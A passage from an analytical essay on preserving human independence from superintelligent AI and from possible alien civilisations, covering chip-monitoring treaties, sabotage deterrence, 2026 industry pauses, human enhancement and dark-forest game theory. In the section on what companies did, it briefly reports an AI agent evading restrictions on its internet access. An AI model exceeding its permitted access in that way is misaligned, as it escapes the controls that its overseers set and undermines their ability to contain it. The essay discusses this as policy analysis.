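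Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about remote checks. Owners of existing chips could refuse to install the necessary software, and each country would suspect the other of hiding chips. So inspectors would have to find the chips first, using customs records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and would initially need physical access to them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

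If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about four years to complete the 10²⁴ operations that the treaty allows. But Scher and colleagues cite research that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as training becomes more efficient. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would require only 1/81 as many after four years, and the same 16 chips could do it in about 18 days.

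Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips, but at that rate they would have to monitor single chips in about two and a half years, and eventually home computers. Aguirre cites a slower rate for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year, which would delay the problem by only six months. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7 in one step, which would ordinarily take nearly two years.

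For this reason the draft treaty would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and inspectors could interview them. Their argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now that AI does a growing share of AI research. They acknowledge that once AI can do much of this work, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive.

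### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a kind of restraint that doesn't require a treaty. It argues that a state would sabotage a rival that seemed close to dominating it through AI, perhaps first by hacking the rival's training runs and eventually by bombing its data centres. If every state expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate the others. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear attack.

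The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, whereas a saboteur would have to strike before any attack, based on a guess about a rival's research. Outsiders can't verify how fast Anthropic is progressing even when the company invites them in, so a foreign government might strike too early or too late. A company can also restart a ruined training run from a saved copy.

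The United States and Israel are widely believed to have used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The attack didn't start a war, which supports the idea that states can sabotage one another without escalation. But Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* warns that sabotage could escalate further. If both sides thought their survival was at stake, it would stop only when one side could no longer attack or neither could build advanced AI, and either outcome would probably mean a catastrophic war. This may be too pessimistic about governments that have avoided nuclear war for 80 years. But the threat of sabotage works only if states are willing to carry it out, so it may be more useful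 for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Scher and colleagues also reserve it for when diplomacy and sanctions fail.

### What companies and governments have done

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

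On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed slower development. On 30 November Amodei went further. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage, until at least January.

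UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that no accident prompted the delay and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. The delay was short, but Anthropic still gave something up, since it had just sold $81.3 billion of shares to investors who presumably expect growth.

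Amodei also wants a federal law, because he thinks some companies won't follow voluntary measures. The law would require companies to assess the risks before each training run and let a regulator block dangerous models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits might make a superintelligence easier to manage, but it would still be more powerful than people.

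None of these pauses is binding, and any company can end its own. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls and outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

Agreements between the United States and China have so far been about communication. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

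After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi more generally urged both countries to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back. A channel for reporting accidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither country has agreed to limit the AI it builds.

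The rules that do bind companies have other purposes. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China opposes the measure. Export controls like these may slow China, but they don't slow American companies, and they may convince China that it is in a race. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others, but, as Aguirre points out, it doesn't stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

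### The case against holding back

Waiting could lead to many avoidable deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would bring treatments that prevented one death in ten, a ten-year delay would mean about 60 million people died who could have been saved. Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later and calls this a real drawback. He replies that narrower tools could provide most of the benefits. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gives this some support, since it took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He also argues that almost everyone would still enjoy the remaining benefits if humanity waited, though people who died during the wait would not.

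A small reduction in the risk of extinction could still outweigh this. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people now alive. But if the only danger were that people would lose their independence to a kind machine, someone dying of cancer might reasonably still want it built.

Critics also fear that a ban would concentrate power. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would initially control the governing council, and inspectors would track chips and researchers around the world. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, people would live with the surveillance for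 decades before it prevented anything.

### Could people keep up?

AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) points out that an AI system could upgrade its own mind and make copies of itself, while people can do neither. Some people hope that biology or engineering will change this.

Embryo selection is the closest to ordinary medicine. Couples who use IVF often have several embryos, and a genetic test can estimate which would grow into the most intelligent adult. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of 10 embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points on average. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The highest of 10 is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. Choosing from 100 embryos would add only about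 7 more points.

That would have required much better genetic predictions than anyone could make. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that the predictions then available would produce a gain of only about 2.5 points. Companies have since started selling such tests and claim larger gains.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered growing eggs and sperm from stem cells, which would allow several generations of selection in a laboratory. They thought ten generations might add as many as 130 IQ points, but nobody has yet had a child this way. Children also take a long time to grow up. If superintelligence took another 20 years to arrive, a child born in 2027 would be 19 by then, and Paul Christiano gives it about a one in three chance of arriving within one year.

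Brain-computer interfaces could help adults keep pace. In 2024, the first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink, a man paralysed below the shoulders, used it to control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, roughly as well as most people do with a mouse. The implant has given him back some independence in everyday life, but it is far slower than the connections between computers. A home internet connection can carry 100 million bits a second.

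A faster connection might not help much, because the brain may be the bottleneck. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game. A supporter of implants could reply that this measures only what people do, and that an implant might also pick up thoughts they don't act on. But the person would still think no faster than before.

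Brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer, would remove that limit. An emulated person could run faster on better hardware and make copies of herself. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many, and emulating one would take more than a wiring diagram. AI might greatly speed up this research, but an AI able to do that might already be more capable than the people it was helping.

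### Would a merged human still be independent?

Suppose an implant connects a woman's brain to an AI system that does most of her thinking. The system is a tool, however clever, if she can disconnect it, manage without it and reverse its decisions. Otherwise, she is in much the same position as the ministers who couldn't take back their hospitals. A company that can change the implant's software without her consent dominates her in Pettit's sense, even if it never changes it. An emulated person would be even more exposed, because whoever ran the computer could pause her, edit her memories or delete her.

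But humanity could change greatly without losing its independence. Meiji Japan gave up much of its old society and remained independent. If people chose to change gradually, and could stop or reverse the changes, their descendants might think in ways nobody today would recognise and still decide their own future.

But people would probably not all upgrade together. Some would refuse, and many more couldn't afford the upgrade. Those who upgraded would then be a stronger power themselves, and everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

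## Would the same answers hold for an extraterrestrial power?

Unlike machines and upgraded humans, an extraterrestrial civilisation would not come from human society. Nobody has found one, so claims about its strength or goals rest on general arguments.

### Older and probably stronger

The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old, and people have had radio for little more than a century. Another civilisation is therefore very unlikely to be at the same stage as humanity. A much younger one would have no transmitters to detect, so any civilisation people found would probably be older.

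Kipping, Frank and Scharf add in *Contact Inequality* (2020) that long-lasting civilisations make up a larger share of those around at any given moment than of all those that ever arise. Suppose 99 civilisations last 1,000 years each and one lasts a million, and all of them start at random times. At a random moment, the expected number of long-lived civilisations is about ten times that of short-lived ones. In their model, first contact is more likely to be with a civilisation older than ours as long as average lifetimes could plausibly be more than about 2.7 times humanity's age as a technological species. If that age is counted from the first radio signals, the threshold is only a few hundred years.

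This would be wrong if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged. Kipping and colleagues think that hiding would take deliberate effort and a lot of resources. They accept that an older civilisation isn't necessarily more advanced, though they expect it to be.

Such a civilisation might also consist of machines. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, argued in 2003 that cultures improve intelligence whenever they can, so a culture millions of years old would probably have replaced biological brains with something better. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, similarly argues that if a civilisation builds thinking machines 300 years after inventing radio and lasts a million years, all its minds are biological for only 0.03% of that time.

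Both arguments generalise from a change that hasn't happened even on Earth, and some civilisations might ban such machines or never manage to build them. We also couldn't infer what aliens wanted from the fact that they were machines. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an alien civilisation would seek self-preservation and resources whatever its final goals. This is instrumental convergence again, and Thorstad's objection still applies, since a civilisation can want resources without attacking everyone who has some.

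### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, the universe is like a forest full of armed hunters. A hunter who meets another can't tell whether the stranger is friendly, so he shoots first.

Suppose two civilisations have detected each other, and each can strike or wait. If both wait, each gets 10. If only one strikes, it gets 8 and its victim gets 0. If both strike, each gets 3. If the other side waits with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* on average and striking is worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so a civilisation should wait only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. A civilisation that thinks the chances are even should strike, although both would be better off if both waited. Political scientists call this a Hobbesian trap. The AI race between two governments has the same structure, but the governments could send inspectors to each other.

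Talking might not help either. At a distance of 100 light-years, a question and its answer take 200 years. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that the two sides couldn't understand each other by exchanging signals, however long they tried. On an influential philosophical view, words get their meaning from how people use them, so learning an unknown language requires interacting with its speakers in a shared setting. A radio astronomer can't point at a rabbit and hear what the locals say, as a traveller can. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that publishing the location of an alien civilisation would be very dangerous.

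The difficulty of translating human language may be overstated. A long archive of video would show people using words while they cooked, argued and played football, which might give an alien some of the context it needs to understand them. But even an alien that understood a promise perfectly would have no reason to believe it.

In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) tested the reasoning in a simulation. The simulated civilisations grow more advanced over time and can hide, attack or do nothing. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked a growing neighbour if they were unsure what it would want later. But in the simulation, attacks arrive instantly and a stronger attacker always destroys a weaker target.

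This matters because the trap depends heavily on how well a first strike protects the attacker. If mutual strikes left each side with a payoff of 1 instead of 3, a civilisation would need to be only one-third sure that the other would wait before choosing to wait itself.

### How safe is a first strike?

The physics seems to favour the attacker. According to *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), a one-tonne object at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Earth might also get almost no warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a craft travelling so close to light speed that less than an hour passes on board for every year on Earth. Its signals would arrive only 0.15 seconds before the craft.

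Korhonen nevertheless thinks an attack would be a gamble. To prevent all retaliation, the attacker would have to identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and escape punishment by anyone else. If it were 95% sure of each, it would still have an 18.5% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁴), which Korhonen treats as the chance of a counterattack. At 90%, that chance rises to 34%. These confidence levels are invented, and a surviving victim might hide rather than retaliate, so the real chance of punishment could be lower.

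The attacker's information would also be old. Korhonen estimates that neighbouring civilisations would be about 200 light-years apart if the galaxy contained a million of them, evenly spread. An attack would arrive at least 400 years after the signals that prompted it left the victim. People had no steam engines 400 years ago, and they might have settlements far from Earth 400 years from now.

A few survivors could eventually become a threat. Korhonen gives the example of 5,000 people whose numbers grow by 1% a year. They would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen puts it at little more than 700, but even 1,400 years is short for a civilisation trying to secure its future for millions of years.

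The obvious objection is that a much older civilisation could destroy humanity without risk, because humanity could not retaliate. Korhonen replies that a civilisation with nothing to fear from people would gain no security by killing them. If it worried about what they might become, it could have stationed automated weapons around most stars long ago and would hardly have waited for them to invent radio. This is a fairly good argument that aliens would not exterminate humanity out of fear. As Korhonen acknowledges, it doesn't exclude other motives, such as a religious duty to destroy inferior species. Even a peaceful alien power would dominate humanity in Pettit's sense if it could destroy Earth whenever it liked.

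An attacker must also consider civilisations it hasn't detected. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen analyses of whether to strike first and found that ten assume all the players are known. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation has a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it. If no outsider acts, the civilisation can expect to survive for 2.63 of three periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish the strike, or might destroy the hostile neighbour and so help a civilisation that had held back. If the chance of any outsider acting is above 44.5%, striking can be the worse choice, depending on what the civilisation believes outsiders would do. Over about 200 periods, that threshold falls to 3.9%.

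Dam's result shows that nobody can justify a first strike by looking only at the two civilisations involved. The case for waiting is open to the same doubt, so the result doesn't favour peace.

Jebari and Asker (2024) also revise the bleak picture in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. If these civilisations haven't attacked humanity or one another, something may be preventing them, and two civilisations that both reasoned this way could avoid the trap. The argument is encouraging, but Jebari and Asker don't identify what prevents the attacks, and both sides would have to trust it.

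### Civilisations that spread

A civilisation that expanded across galaxies could reach people without having heard from them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed until they meet one another, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there.

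The first of the model's three parameters describes how strongly the chance of a grabby civilisation appearing rises with time. Life may have to pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* of them, the chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six hard steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.

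Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from Earth's history. Earth can support life for roughly 5.4 billion years. If *n* hard steps occur in that time, the gaps before, between and after them should average 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests *n* is about 12.5. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. They use 6 as a middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

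The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations appear overall. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as a typical one for such a civilisation to begin, whether or not humans ever become grabby. The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer from astronomers seeing no alien-controlled regions. If the universe were not expanding, a civilisation that started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible from Earth for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only about 110 million years. Seeing no alien-controlled regions is therefore less surprising if aliens expand quickly.

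The model predicts that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that humanity might meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The lower figure is over 600 times as long as our species has existed. Humanity's descendants might meet the other civilisation as equals if they had also spread through space by then, but if they had stayed on Earth, they would be inside its territory.

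Hanson and colleagues use the model to explain why humans appeared so early. Many stars will last far longer than the sun, and with several hard steps most civilisations should arise late in the universe's history. But grabby civilisations will eventually leave no room for new ones, so any others have to arise before then. If there are fewer than three hard steps and planets around long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, humanity isn't especially early and there is less to explain.

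The main criticism, made in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), is that machines could expand without producing signs that distant astronomers would notice. An empty sky would then be weak evidence that nobody is coming, and searching the Moon for alien artifacts might be more useful than looking for galaxy-sized power plants. Hanson and colleagues concede that expansion might be slower and cause only subtle changes. If so, the estimate of when humanity would meet aliens is much less reliable.

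### Should people send messages?

In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a short description of humanity towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. In 2017 the group METI International sent a message to a planet of Luyten's Star, which is about 12 light-years away, so an answer could arrive in the 2040s.

Many astronomers oppose sending messages to aliens. Broadview quotes Stephen Hawking's warning that a visit from aliens might turn out for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. This comparison is weak evidence about aliens because it is based on human conquerors. But a message can't be recalled if it proves to be a mistake.

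Supporters reply that Earth is already detectable. Kipping and colleagues list air pollution, the heat of cities and satellites among the signs that an advanced civilisation might notice. Earth's atmosphere has also contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and this might reveal that the planet has life. But stray radio signals are much harder to detect than scientists once thought, according to Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020). A powerful beam aimed at one star could be noticeable where stray signals are not, and it would show that somebody wanted attention. The supporters' reply is therefore good only if the aliens have very good telescopes and have pointed them at Earth.

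Korhonen considers messages fairly low-risk for a different reason. A paranoid civilisation would have to wonder whether the message was bait, sent by someone powerful to lure hostile civilisations into the open. That suspicion might deter a cautious civilisation, but not one strong enough to ignore the danger.

The astronomer Jacob Haqq-Misra argues that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad, according to The Planetary Society's *The policy implications of active SETI* (2023). I think that favours waiting, because the stars will still be there in a century, when people may know more, and any benefits of a conversation would probably take decades or centuries to arrive.

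No treaty stops anyone with a suitable transmitter from sending a message to extraterrestrials. Since 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics has asked people who detect an alien signal to consult internationally before replying, but its declaration of principles is voluntary and doesn't cover first messages. Without a binding rule, the least cautious group decides for everyone. If ten groups decided independently, each with a 10% chance of choosing to transmit, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

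### How aliens differ from machines

Distance is humanity's main protection from aliens, though it would do little against an AI system that started on Earth. A civilisation 100 light-years away could now be receiving a radio broadcast from 1926. If it launched a probe today at a tenth of the speed of light, the probe would take 1,000 years to arrive. Even a government that could destroy Earth would find it hard to govern it from that distance, because each order would take a century to arrive.

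A message could cause trouble much sooner. In 2018 the astronomers Michael Hippke and John Learned argued that nobody could be certain that a complex message from aliens was harmless. It might contain a program, or instructions for building a machine, that served the sender's purposes. Refusing to run the program would work only if everyone with a copy refused.

In most other ways humanity's position would be weaker than it is with AI. People train AI systems, test them and supply their electricity, but they would have no influence over how an alien civilisation developed and no supplies to cut off. Korhonen thinks comparative advantage should still make trade worthwhile, but carrying goods between stars would take enormous amounts of energy. The most likely thing to trade is information, such as music or the genetics of Earth's species, and a seller can't take it back if the buyer doesn't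 pay.

Fearon's commitment problem would also be reversed. Humanity is the declining side in a conflict with AI, but it might look like the rising side to an older civilisation that had stopped advancing, and it couldn't credibly promise to remain harmless.

Settlements beyond Earth would make humanity harder to destroy in one attack. But Korhonen advises caution about sending probes to other stars, because any craft that can cross interstellar space quickly is also a weapon. A one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would hit a planet with about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Any inhabitants might respond to it as an attack before learning that it was only carrying cameras.
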